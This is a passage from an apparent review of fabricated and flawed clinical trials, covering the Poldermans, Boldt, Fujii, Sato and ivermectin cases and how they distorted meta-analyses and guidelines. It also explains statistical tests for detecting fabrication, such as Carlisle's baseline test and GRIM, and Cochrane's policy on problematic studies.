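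Pooling those two figures with the fixed-effect formula gives about 1.23, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.55. The DECREASE trials carry only about 5% of the weight, but adding them means the increase in deaths is no longer statistically significant. They had much less influence on the estimate for non-fatal heart attacks, which beta blockers reduced by about 30% whether or not Wijeysundera and colleagues included them. A panel that focused on heart attacks could therefore still see a benefit.

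The remaining evidence relies heavily on POISE, which supplies about four fifths of the weight in the estimate for deaths. In February 2014 the European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) made this its main objection. The society called the POISE dose very high and argued that a lower dose, started several days before surgery, might help or harm. Critics replied that the slow-release tablets used in POISE delivered roughly as much drug as 75 mg a day of ordinary metoprolol, which few cardiologists would consider extreme. Even if the society was right about the dose, its argument was a reason to withdraw the recommendation. Wijeysundera and colleagues concluded that, without DECREASE, there was too little evidence to draw conclusions about starting treatment two or more days before surgery.

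### The dispute over deaths

The Imperial group also estimated that the European advice might be causing up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom, and the BMJ reported the estimate in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*. The group started from the 47,286 people a year who died within 30 days of intermediate- or high-risk surgery. If beta blockers multiply the risk of death by 1.27, avoiding them would prevent 21% of those deaths, or about 10,000.

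This is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because it assumes that every one of those patients would otherwise have started a beta blocker because of the guideline, although many did not qualify or were already taking one. Even on that assumption, the confidence interval runs from about 500 to 17,500 deaths.

In January 2014 Francis and his colleague Graham Cole went further, suggesting in the *European Heart Journal*, the society's own publication, that the advice might have caused 800,000 deaths across Europe. The journal withdrew the article within 48 hours, saying it needed review (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les bêtabloquants en préopératoire font encore polémique*). Nobody has established how many patients died. The evidence that the advice increased deaths is stronger than the evidence for any of the totals, and the argument over the totals probably distracted from it.

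The society and its American counterparts had meanwhile issued an interim statement that doctors should not routinely start beta blockers before surgery. But the class I recommendation stood until 31 July 2014 (Cole and Francis, 2014, *Perioperative β blockade*), more than two and a half years after Erasmus dismissed Poldermans. The 2014 American guideline advised patients already taking beta blockers to continue, allowed doctors to consider the drugs for some patients at higher cardiac risk, and told doctors not to start them on the day of surgery.

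### Fujii's anaesthesia trials and the mannitol trials

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published a very large number of trials, many testing drugs to prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. Toho University in Tokyo dismissed him after he published several studies without an ethics committee's approval, according to The Scientist's *The Retraction Mother Lode*. Investigators for Japan's anaesthesiology society then examined his work and found extensive fabrication. John Carlisle showed independently that the trials' numbers were too regular to have arisen by chance. The investigators marked 183 papers for retraction. More than a decade later, journals had retracted 172, according to Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023).

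Fujii's trials seem to have distorted treatment advice less than one might expect from their number. Many other groups had tested the same drugs, and Alison Avenell, a health services researcher at the University of Aberdeen, and her colleagues think that only this large body of independent work limited his influence. The case had more effect on methods for detecting fabrication than on the treatment of nausea.

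Nobody, by contrast, has proved misconduct in the trials of high-dose mannitol for head injury. Mannitol reduces swelling by drawing water out of the brain. A Cochrane review included several strikingly favourable trials by one Brazilian neurosurgeon, who died before anyone had resolved the questions about them. Ian Roberts, an editor of Cochrane's reviews on injuries, and his colleagues could not confirm that the trials had taken place. Cochrane's reviewers eventually removed the trials. Roberts and colleagues used the episode in the *BMJ* in 2015 as an example of how reviewers can pool unverified data.

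The mannitol case is more typical of what reviewers face than the Boldt or Fujii cases. A university or hospital can search its own archives for a trial's patients, but reviewers can only write to the authors. If the authors have died or do not answer, reviewers cannot establish whether the patients existed.

### Yoshihiro Sato and fracture prevention

Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese bone researcher, reported trials in people with stroke, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease, who often fall and break bones. In 2016 Avenell and three colleagues published an analysis that raised serious doubts about 33 trials from his group. By May 2019 journals had retracted 27 of the 33. Their reasons included fabrication, plagiarism, authorship misconduct and unresolved concerns about the data, so not all 27 are proven fabrications.

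The same researchers, Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, then studied how far the trials' influence had spread in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (2019). They selected the 12 trials that reported hip fractures and had appeared in journals with an impact factor above 4, reasoning that these had probably influenced the most people. The 12 reports described a total of 3,182 participants. Four of the larger ones show how good the results looked.

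| Patients | Treatment | Hip fractures, control group | Hip fractures, treated group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Folate and vitamin B12 | 27 of 314 | 6 of 314 | 0.22 |
| Women with Alzheimer's disease | Risedronate (a bone drug) with vitamin D and calcium | 19 of 250 | 5 of 250 | 0.26 |
| Women with Alzheimer's disease | Vitamins K and D with calcium | 15 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.13 |
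| Parkinson's disease | Alendronate (a bone drug) with vitamin D | 14 of 144 | 4 of 144 | 0.29 |

Treatments that work in quite different ways, or may not work at all, each appeared to prevent between 71% and 87% of hip fractures.

In August 2016 the team searched for guidelines, reviews and clinical trials that cited any of the 12 reports. Where a meta-analysis had published enough data, they recalculated it without Sato's trials. Otherwise one investigator judged whether the conclusions would hold without them, then discussed each case with a second investigator. In November 2018 the team searched for corrections.

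The team found 68 relevant publications, of which 32 reported other clinical trials. Another four were reviews that cited Sato's work but did not use its data, mostly because the reviewers already had doubts about it. The remaining 32 were reviews and guidelines, and the team judged how removing Sato's trials would affect each one.

| Type of publication | Number | Findings likely to change | Unclear | Unlikely to change |
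|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews on fractures | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reviews on falls | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other reviews | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines and effectiveness reviews | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 13 | 8 | 11 |

The best-documented example is a 2006 meta-analysis of vitamin K by Cockayne and colleagues. With three of Sato's trials included, the odds ratio for hip fracture was 0.23 (0.12 to 0.47). Without them it was 0.30 (0.05 to 1.74). The estimate changed little, but the interval now ran from a 95% reduction in the odds to a 74% increase, so the remaining trials gave almost no evidence about whether vitamin K prevents hip fractures. Cockayne and colleagues had published this second analysis themselves in 2006, long before any retraction, because the three trials came from a single centre and enrolled patients at unusually high risk. They still concluded, with some caution, that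 vitamin K helps prevent fractures. The published version of Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guideline cited only their meta-analysis as evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and it omitted their caution.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed fracture prevention in 2007. Six of Sato's trials were its only evidence that bisphosphonates (the drug class that includes risedronate and alendronate) prevent fractures in patients at high risk of falling. Three were its only evidence that risedronate prevents hip fractures at 2.5 mg a day, a dose approved in Japan but not in the United States. The American College of Physicians cited four of the trials in a guideline based on this review. When the agency updated the review in 2012, it still had no trial of the low dose by anyone other than Sato.

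Some panels were more careful. Scottish guideline writers doubted that the folate and vitamin B12 trial applied to their own population, because its participants were all Japanese stroke patients. American stroke experts relied on the same trial when they discussed fractures but did not recommend the vitamins routinely. Neither group suspected fraud, but both limited the trial's influence by asking whether the evidence applied to their patients.

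Eight later randomised trials, with 5,154 participants in total, cited Sato's reports as part of their rationale. The largest gave 2,919 people either vitamin B12 with folate or a placebo for two years and found no effect on fractures. Avenell and colleagues found no trials of bisphosphonates by other groups in patients with stroke, Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, and suggest that Sato's results may have discouraged such trials. This is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers rarely publish their reasons for not doing a trial.

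By November 2018, only one of the 68 publications appeared to have been reassessed. This was the vitamin K meta-analysis, which Cockayne's group corrected 12 years after publishing it. Of 40 publications that cited any of the 12 trials after its retraction, 34 expressed no concern. Missing database labels contributed to the problem, since by July 2019 only seven of the 12 were marked as retracted in both PubMed and Ovid Medline, two common ways of searching the medical literature.

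The count of 13 changed conclusions depends partly on the judgement of Avenell and colleagues, who had exposed Sato's trials. They didn't contact the people who wrote the 68 publications, who might have disagreed. The true number of affected reviews and guidelines is probably higher, because they examined only 12 of the 33 suspect trials and probably missed some guidelines, which the main databases index poorly. They could not measure what happened to patients.

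### Early warnings and slow corrections

In each of the four cases in which investigators or journals eventually acted, somebody had noticed a problem years earlier.

| Researcher | Early warning | First formal finding or retraction | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt | 2004: an official investigation of Boldt and others from the University of Giessen began, but stopped for lack of evidence | 2010 | 240 retractions by August 2026 |
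| Fujii | 2000: a frequent co-author learned of suspicions and took no action | 2012 | 172 retractions by August 2026 |
| Poldermans | 2008: reviewers rated DECREASE I at high risk of bias | 2011 | European class I advice stood until July 2014 |
| Sato | 2004 to 2007: other research groups expressed concerns | 2016 | 124 retractions by August 2026 |

The retraction totals come from Retraction Watch's running list. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report a median of 21 months between a trial's publication and its retraction. Sato's 12 trials took between five and 22 years to be retracted.

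Wiedermann and Joannidis point out that Boldt published more than 200 single-centre trials in 25 years, many from a city hospital with fewer resources than a university, and that the number alone should have raised concern. A check for implausibly large effects would have identified DECREASE I and most of Sato's work, but not Boldt's seven older starch trials, which had an unremarkable risk ratio of 0.91. Those trials resemble the modest fabrications that GRADE raters have little reason to question.

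The researchers also helped interpret their own results. Boldt wrote 21 of the 124 favourable reviews of starch published between 1975 and 2010, according to an editorial quoted in Retraction Watch's *A 'very cautious' process* (2020). Sato's group published more than 30 reviews and meta-analyses, and Poldermans led a guideline committee. A panel member who read widely could have read the same few people's work several times and mistaken it for independent agreement.

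How much a group's trials distorted a pooled result depended largely on how much other research existed on the question. There were enough independent trials of starch and beta blockers for reviewers to detect harm from these treatments once they removed the suspect data. There was little other evidence on fractures in people with Parkinson's disease, so removing Sato's trials left doctors without an answer.

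Reviewers still have to decide what to do with a discredited author's trials when no journal has retracted them. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that in 2018 the University of Giessen recommended retracting every article for which Boldt was the responsible author, even without explicit proof of falsification. The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* did not retract eight more of his papers until February 2026. One of them, a 2009 trial, had been cited 17 times since 2020. Martin Tramèr, who edited the journal when the scandal broke and had exempted those papers, questioned whether journals need to remove everything Boldt wrote.

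Tramèr may have a point about letters and opinion pieces, but for trials the evidence favours the university's position. Carlisle examined 79 of Boldt's randomised trials and found suspicious statistical patterns in almost the same proportion of retracted trials (13 of 44) as unretracted ones (10 of 35).

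## Statistical tests for fabricated results, 2012 to 2026

John Carlisle could assess the trials of Boldt and Fujii without seeing any patient records, because random assignment leaves predictable patterns in the tables of a trial report. People who invent results rarely reproduce those patterns, and some publish arithmetically impossible averages. Since 2012, statisticians and volunteer investigators have developed tests to detect such mistakes.

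### Carlisle's baseline test

Most trial reports include a baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and other characteristics before treatment. A reader can use each row to calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. In *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, Nick Brown (2017) gives the example of two groups of 100 people with mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74. Their standard deviations, which measure how much ages vary within each group, are 8.71 and 8.52. The p-value is about 0.64.

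If a trial was properly randomised, all baseline differences between its groups are due to chance, and the p-values for those differences should spread evenly between 0 and 1. About a tenth should fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A fabricator who wants to show that randomisation worked will tend to write similar averages for the groups in every row of the baseline table, which gives too many p-values near 1. Most fabricators probably don't realise that the averages they invent affect the p-values.

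Carlisle recalculates each p-value by two or three methods and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which gives the trial's authors the benefit of the doubt. Then he combines the rows by Stouffer's method. The analyst converts each p-value to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, and calculates

$$Z=\frac{z_1+z_2+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where *k* is the number of rows. Brown works through a table with five rows:

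| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| z-score | 1.64 | 0.99 | −0.18 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

The z-scores add up to 4.54, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03. A value this high would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Adding five more rows with p-values between 0.78 and 0.87 lowers that probability to 0.2%.

A 2% probability that a result arose by chance proves little about one trial, since about one honest trial in 50 would produce a result that unlikely. The test is much stronger when an analyst applies it to many trials by the same person. Honest researchers occasionally publish an odd table, but their trials as a group should look random. In 2012, Carlisle tested 168 of Fujii's trials together and found that their numbers were too regular.

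According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*, the test later exposed fabricated data in the work of a surgical group led by Mario Schietroma. WHO had used the group's trials in its guidelines on giving patients extra oxygen around the time of surgery. Journals retracted the trials, and WHO revised the guidelines.

### The test on 5,087 trials

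*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) applied the test to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthetic journals and two general medical journals. Journals had already retracted 72 of these trials. Carlisle used two thresholds to count the trials whose groups were too alike or too different.

| | Retracted trials (72) | Other trials (5,015) |
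|---|---|---|
| Combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1 (10% expected) | 31 (43%) | 763 (15.2%) |
| Probability below 1 in 10,000 | 8 (11%) | 82 (1.6%) |

At most about one of the unretracted trials would be expected to fall beyond the stricter threshold by chance. For 43 unretracted trials, the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵, so their baseline numbers could not be correct. Carlisle found the same excess in all eight journals, with no difference between the anaesthetic and general journals.

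The test is hard to use for screening. If 50 of 1,000 trials were fabricated, and analysts flagged them as often as Carlisle flagged retracted trials, the looser threshold would catch about 22 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 genuine trials. Fewer than one flagged trial in five would be fabricated. The stricter threshold almost eliminates false alarms due to chance, but in Carlisle's sample it caught only eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them by Fujii. Journals had retracted some of the others for reasons such as missing ethics approval, so their data may have been real.

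When Carlisle looked instead for authors with at least two trials beyond a threshold of 1 in 100, he identified Boldt, Fujii and Scott Reuben, an American anaesthetist who had also fabricated trials. He also identified 21 authors with 65 unretracted trials between them.

### The PREDIMED diet trial

The *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the eight journals, decided to investigate its trials with a probability below 0.01. One was PREDIMED, an influential Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet for preventing heart disease, which had a probability below 10⁻²¹. Instead of randomising everyone individually, the investigators had assigned some people the same diet as a relative already in the trial and, at one site, had assigned whole clinics to the same diet. People from one household or clinic tend to resemble each other, so the groups differed more than would be expected with individual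 randomisation.

The journal retracted the PREDIMED report in 2018 and published a corrected version. Carlisle (2020) wrote in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* that, in his experience, deceit lay behind the false data he had detected, with one exception, for which he cited the PREDIMED reports. He also noted that some commentators considered the errors serious enough to undermine the corrected version too. The test worked well here because it measures whether the groups look randomly assigned, and they had not been. But a probability of 10⁻²¹ would have been poor grounds for accusing anyone of inventing patients.

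### Innocent explanations for odd baseline tables

Brown looked up three trials from the same journal that ranked high on Carlisle's list and had few baseline variables. He found a likely innocent explanation for each.

The first trial tested a drug for hepatitis B in children. Its three baseline variables were a total liver score and the two scores that add up to it. Stouffer's method treats every variable as independent evidence, so it counted the same difference more than once. Leaving out the total raised the probability from 0.00002 to 0.001, and the two remaining scores were probably related as well.

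The second trial compared three epilepsy drugs. One group averaged 92.0 on an IQ test, well below the other two groups, although it had scored slightly higher than they did on another IQ test. Brown suspected a typing error. If the average was really 103.0, the p-value becomes 0.07, exactly as reported.

Researchers often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The report of the psoriasis trial labelled the spread of patients' ages as standard errors, so Carlisle converted the figures to standard deviations. This gave values of around 80 years, which is absurd for human ages. When Brown treated the published figures as standard deviations, the trial's overall p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.79. Labelling a standard deviation as a standard error makes groups look too alike, while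 the reverse mistake makes them look too different.

Brown admired Carlisle's work and did not claim that three trials were representative. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, measured the effect of these problems in 568 trials from all fields of medicine added to PubMed in February 2022. They repeated the analysis after excluding results that a mislabelled standard error could explain, and again after assuming various correlations between every pair of variables in a trial.

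| | Expected | Observed | After allowing for mislabelling | Assuming correlation of 0.4 | Assuming correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups too alike | 5% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Groups too different | 5% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 8.1% |
| Either | 10% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

Klang and Olsson consider a correlation of 0.8 among all variables unlikely, so they conclude that many trials have real problems with randomisation. That seems fair, but the 26.2% is a poor measure of how much fabrication there is. Most of the excess comes from trials whose groups differ too much at baseline. Brown doubted that many fabricators would publish large baseline differences, because these might attract a reviewer's attention. Trials whose groups are too alike are better evidence of fabrication, but there were only about 16 more of them than expected. A moderate correlation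 of 0.4 would account for all of these extra trials.

Rounding can also distort the test. If a journal rounds mean ages of 43.31 and 42.74 to whole years, both become 43 and the p-value rises from 0.64 to 1. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, used a different statistical test from Stouffer's to check whether p-values from simulated honest trials were evenly spread. Heavy rounding produced false alarms 43% of the time, at a threshold meant to give 5%. Skewed data, such as lengths of hospital stay, had much the same effect.

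Barnett's alternative compares the sizes of the baseline differences with what randomisation should produce, and it can use percentages as well as averages. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of most kinds of honest trial, but 11% when the variables were strongly correlated. It detected 84% of simulated tables in which the groups were too different, but only 16% when Barnett copied half of one group's results into the other. The method is therefore least sensitive to groups that are too similar, the pattern that careless fabricators are most likely to leave in a single trial. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* takes a simpler approach and compares suspect p-values with those from many authentic trials, which already reflect ordinary rounding and correlation.

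A normal result on a statistical test does not show that a trial is genuine. One group tested trials in spine journals, found no evidence of systematic fraud, and told readers they could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a reply, objects that published numbers can reveal errors or improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish their cause. It therefore advises against inferring either the presence or the absence of fraud.

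### GRIM and other checks of published numbers

The baseline test estimates probabilities, but some published results are impossible. GRIM, a test that Brown helped to develop, checks whether an average can exist given the number of patients. Suppose 15 patients complete a questionnaire scored in whole numbers, and the report gives a mean of 10.48. The scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 157 gives a mean of 10.47 and a total of 158 gives 10.53, so a mean of 10.48 is impossible.

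If 15 patients give whole-number scores, their mean can end in only 15 of the 100 possible two-digit decimals, so a mean invented at random has an 85% chance of failing the test. With 60 patients, the chance is 40%. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, and the test is useless unless the report gives more decimals. Analysts also have to know how precisely investigators recorded the data, because weights measured to a tenth of a kilogram allow ten times as many averages as whole kilograms do. They also need the number of patients who responded. If one of the 15 skipped the questionnaire, the correct divisor is 14.

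GRIMMER extends this reasoning to standard deviations. If the 15 scores add up to 157, the sum of their squares must be an odd whole number, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The standard deviation can then be 2.00 or 2.03 but nothing in between, so a report that gives 2.01 or 2.02 contains an error. A fabricator could pass GRIM by choosing a possible mean and still fail GRIMMER.

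SPRITE searches for sets of individual scores that would produce the published mean and standard deviation. The software typically starts with scores that have the right mean, then repeatedly raises one and lowers another until the standard deviation matches. Suppose 20 patients have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 7 after treatment on a depression scale from 0 to 27. Any matching set has most patients at or near zero and a few with very high scores. If the report also states that nobody scored above 10, the published figures can't all be correct.

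DEBIT applies to yes-or-no data recorded as 1 or 0, such as whether a patient smokes. The mean and the number of patients determine the standard deviation of such data. If 20 of 50 patients smoke, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation must be 0.49, so any other reported figure is wrong.

The program statcheck extracts test results from a paper and recalculates the p-values. For example, a t-statistic of 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of patients minus the number of groups) gives a p-value of 0.04, so statcheck would flag a reported value of 0.01. It was designed for the standard format of psychology papers, but many medical trials report their results in tables that it cannot read.

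A trial can also fail any of these checks because of a typing error or an unreported dropout. Reviewers therefore have reason to write to a trial's authors about one impossible mean, and to leave the trial out if its main outcome contains many, whether or not anyone can explain them.

### Two audits by Audit Clinical Evidence

In 2026 Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu founded Audit Clinical Evidence, a project that applies these tests to influential trials and publishes the results. They describe their procedure in a guest article, *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026). They recalculate each paper's statistics, screen its images for duplication, and compare it with its registration and ethics documents. They then send a report to the journal and publish the correspondence.

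In *Audit of Abdelbasset et al. (2019)*, Mvududu (2026) examined three reports on exercise for depression in people with heart failure. The main outcome was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored in whole numbers from 0 to 27. Seven of the nine reported pairs of means and standard deviations were impossible. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist who blogs as Health Nerd (2026), explains in *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* that Mvududu tried every possible sample size, so missing patients cannot explain the impossible values.

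The reports also shared baseline characteristics and outcome results, as if they described one trial, but they gave three different ethics approval numbers and did not cite each other. Exercise appeared to reduce depression by about three standard deviations, compared with about one for Ozempic's effect on body weight, by Meyerowitz-Katz's estimate. He could not say whether the trials took place, but concluded that nobody should use them as evidence. The case for excluding them is strong because they have several unrelated types of problem, which no single typing or labelling error could explain.

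The second audit, *Audit of Singh et al. (1997)* (Mvududu, 2026), found a damaging error in a trial that probably did take place. The trial tested strength training in 32 older adults with depression. Its tables labelled the figures in parentheses as standard deviations, but the methods section described them as standard errors, and the paper's test statistics confirmed that they were standard errors.

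Meta-analysts who combine different depression scales divide each trial's difference between groups by its standard deviation. With 15 to 17 patients per group, the standard error is about a quarter of the standard deviation, so a reviewer who mistakes the standard errors in the tables for standard deviations gets an effect about four times too large. The paper supports an effect of at most 0.72 standard deviations. Of 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for the trial, 19 gave a larger one, with a median of 2.74 and a maximum of 5.04. Four, including a Cochrane review, gave exactly 1.75, the result of using one particular depression scale's standard errors as standard deviations.

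Mvududu recommends retraction because the misreporting has distorted so many meta-analyses in this field. The audit found other numbers in the paper that are impossible or cannot be reproduced. A prominent correction of the labels might have prevented most of the harm. The reviewers share the blame, since the methods section contained the right information and they should have looked for it when they saw an effect of 2.74 standard deviations.

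### What raw data reveal

All the checks so far use published summaries, which contain few numbers. Carlisle's 2020 paper shows how much more an editor can find in individual participant data. He assessed all 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. At first the journal requested individual participant data only for suspicious trials. From early 2019 it requested them routinely for trials from seven countries with many submissions, including China, Egypt and Japan.

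Carlisle coloured the spreadsheet cells by value to expose repetition, plotted the columns in their original order, looked for unusual final digits, and recalculated the averages. In one trial's spreadsheet, the columns for one group contained repeated sequences of numbers. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Three other trials, all by the same authors, shared some participants, but their ages, heights or weights differed between trials.

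| | Trials with raw data (153) | Trials without raw data (373) |
|---|---|---|
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle counted copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called a trial a zombie if he thought the false data would have led to its retraction after publication, because the authors had damaged science "by lying or being incompetent". He judged that 26% of the trials were fatally flawed, but did not determine how many of those were fabricated. Some later papers overstate this finding. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that 26% of the trials "contained fabricated data".

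The difference between 44% and 2% partly reflects which trials the journal chose to examine, but early suspicions explain little of it. After the change of policy, Carlisle still found false data in 59 of the 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%), and classed 35 as zombies. It is less clear how far the figures apply elsewhere, because most of the requests went to selected countries and Carlisle alone made the judgements. He knew who the authors were, and acknowledged that this might have influenced him. He also missed false data in some spreadsheets on first reading, which would make the true rate higher.

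A journal that requested raw data only when the baseline test flagged a trial would have missed most of the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01.

Checking spreadsheets takes time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on a single trial with 536 rows, and he could see the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. *Anaesthesia* had already published that trial. Eventually 24 trials with false data appeared in print, most of them in other journals, and Carlisle had classed 15 of the 24 as zombies. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how *Anaesthesia* later requested raw data and statistical code for every trial it sent to peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. Systematic reviewers usually lack a journal's leverage to obtain data, because the trials they assess are already published.

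### Invented data that pass the tests

Mo and colleagues point out that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck will not detect a fabricator who invents plausible patients and calculates the statistics correctly. Someone with basic statistical training can do this without much difficulty, and language models have since made it easier. The fabricator can generate 200 imaginary patients with realistic ages and weights, let a computer assign them to two groups at random, and add a modest benefit to one group's outcomes. The baseline p-values will look random because the assignment was random, the published averages will be possible because they come from a complete dataset, and the raw data will contain no copied blocks.

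Altering a real trial is even simpler. Suppose a trial with 500 patients per group ended with 75 deaths in each. If the investigators recorded 25 of the deaths on the drug as survivals and 25 survivors on placebo as deaths, they could report 50 deaths against 100, and the drug would appear to halve the risk of death. They would have changed 50 of 1,000 records and left the genuine baseline data untouched. Someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with hospital records or a death register to discover the changes.

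## Covid-19 and the first integrity checks before inclusion, 2020 to 2022

Universities and journals took years to discredit Boldt, Fujii and Sato, and systematic reviewers who removed their trials mostly did so afterwards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, reviewers could not wait that long. Investigators posted trial reports as preprints, before peer review, and reviewers pooled the results within weeks. A fabricated trial could influence treatment before any journal had accepted it, let alone retracted it. A Cochrane team responded by checking whether each trial was credible before including it in the analysis.

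### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published an analysis of 96,032 hospital patients with Covid-19, supposedly from 671 hospitals on six continents. Patients who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine appeared to die more often. The data belonged to Surgisphere, a small American company. Within days WHO suspended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial, and France stopped allowing hospitals to prescribe the drug for Covid-19.

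Readers soon found impossible figures in the database, such as 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the whole country had recorded 67. Surgisphere would not let independent auditors see the records, and on 4 June the *Lancet* retracted the paper, 13 days after publishing it. WHO had resumed its trial the day before.

Surgisphere claimed to have hospital records, not a randomised trial, so a review limited to trials would have excluded the paper. But the paper delayed real trials and probably lost them volunteers. The company's data also appeared in a preprint that linked ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasitic infections, to fewer Covid-19 deaths. Advocates in Peru cited the preprint to the government, which added ivermectin to the national treatment guideline in May 2020.

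### Ivermectin and the Elgazzar preprint

In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and colleagues posted a preprint of a randomised trial. Among patients with severe Covid-19, they reported 2 deaths in 100 on ivermectin and 20 in 100 on hydroxychloroquine, a risk ratio of 0.10.

Pierre Kory, an American intensive-care doctor, and colleagues included the trial in an influential early review that favoured ivermectin. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they analysed it as two separate trials. Of the seven randomised outpatient trials they listed, only two met the review's own criteria. Three of the others combined ivermectin with an antibiotic.

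More formal meta-analyses followed in mid-2021. One, in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, estimated that ivermectin cut deaths by 62%. Another, from a team led by Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, put the reduction at 56%.

Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, then noticed plagiarised passages in Elgazzar's preprint and obtained the trial's raw data. Nick Brown, who had helped develop GRIM, analysed the file. It contained dozens of apparently copied patient records, and some patients had died before the trial's stated start date. The preprint server withdrew the report on 14 July 2021.

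| Meta-analysis | Trials pooled | Risk ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| *American Journal of Therapeutics* | All 15 trials | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73) |
| *American Journal of Therapeutics*, recalculated | Without Elgazzar's trial | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95) |
| Hill's team | All 11 trials | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Hill's team, revised | Without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |

With only Elgazzar's trial removed, ivermectin still appeared to halve deaths, and its supporters cited this as proof that the finding was sound. But other trials in the pool were also doubtful. The Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* describes several of the early studies as fabricated and others as having serious data errors. In a Lebanese trial that the journal *Viruses* later retracted, the records of 11 patients appeared many times. The benefit disappeared only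 when Hill's team excluded every trial at high risk of bias. The ordinary risk-of-bias assessment worked fairly well here because many of the doubtful trials also had poor or poorly described methods.

Research on prevention had similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found only four randomised trials. They rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns. They found no significant effect of ivermectin on infections.

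Lawrence, Brown and three colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in September 2021 that meta-analysts should stop relying on published summaries and ask for individual participant data. Doing so would have exposed the copied records in Elgazzar's file, but it would also have excluded many honest trials, because investigators often cannot or will not share their data.

Cochrane's review, published two weeks after the withdrawal, did not find a benefit. For hospital patients, it pooled two trials and got a risk ratio for death of 0.60, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 2.51. The review excluded trials that used hydroxychloroquine as a comparator, so Elgazzar's trial would have been ineligible even if it were genuine. Paul Garner, the review's editor, said in Evidence4Health's *New Cochrane Review* that some of the claimed effects were "frankly not credible" and had driven the conclusions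 of other reviews.

### Cochrane's 2021 policy

On 3 June 2021, six weeks before the preprint server withdrew Elgazzar's report, Cochrane announced its policy of leaving out problematic studies. Bero (2025), in *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity*, says that reviewers who doubt a trial should first ask its investigators for an explanation or more information. If this does not resolve the problem, they should leave the trial out and contact the journal, using Cochrane's template letters.

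The policy came without a validated method for finding such trials. In the accompanying editorial, Cochrane acknowledged that many of the proposed checks were subjective. It warned that classifying a genuine trial as problematic could make a review's conclusions wrong, damage the investigators' reputations and waste the patients' contribution. Cochrane later backed the development of INSPECT-SR to provide a validated method.

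The policy does not bind anyone outside Cochrane. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis based on a search up to October 2025, lists three grounds for excluding a study, none of which concerns whether the trial took place: it was not a randomised trial, it duplicated another publication, or it lacked full text or complete data.

### The Research Integrity Assessment

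The team updating Cochrane's ivermectin review devised its own method, the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA), which Weibel, Popp and colleagues describe in *Identifying and managing problematic trials*. Two reviewers independently apply it to every trial that fits the review's question, before anyone assesses risk of bias. They work through six domains in a fixed order and stop as soon as they find grounds for exclusion.

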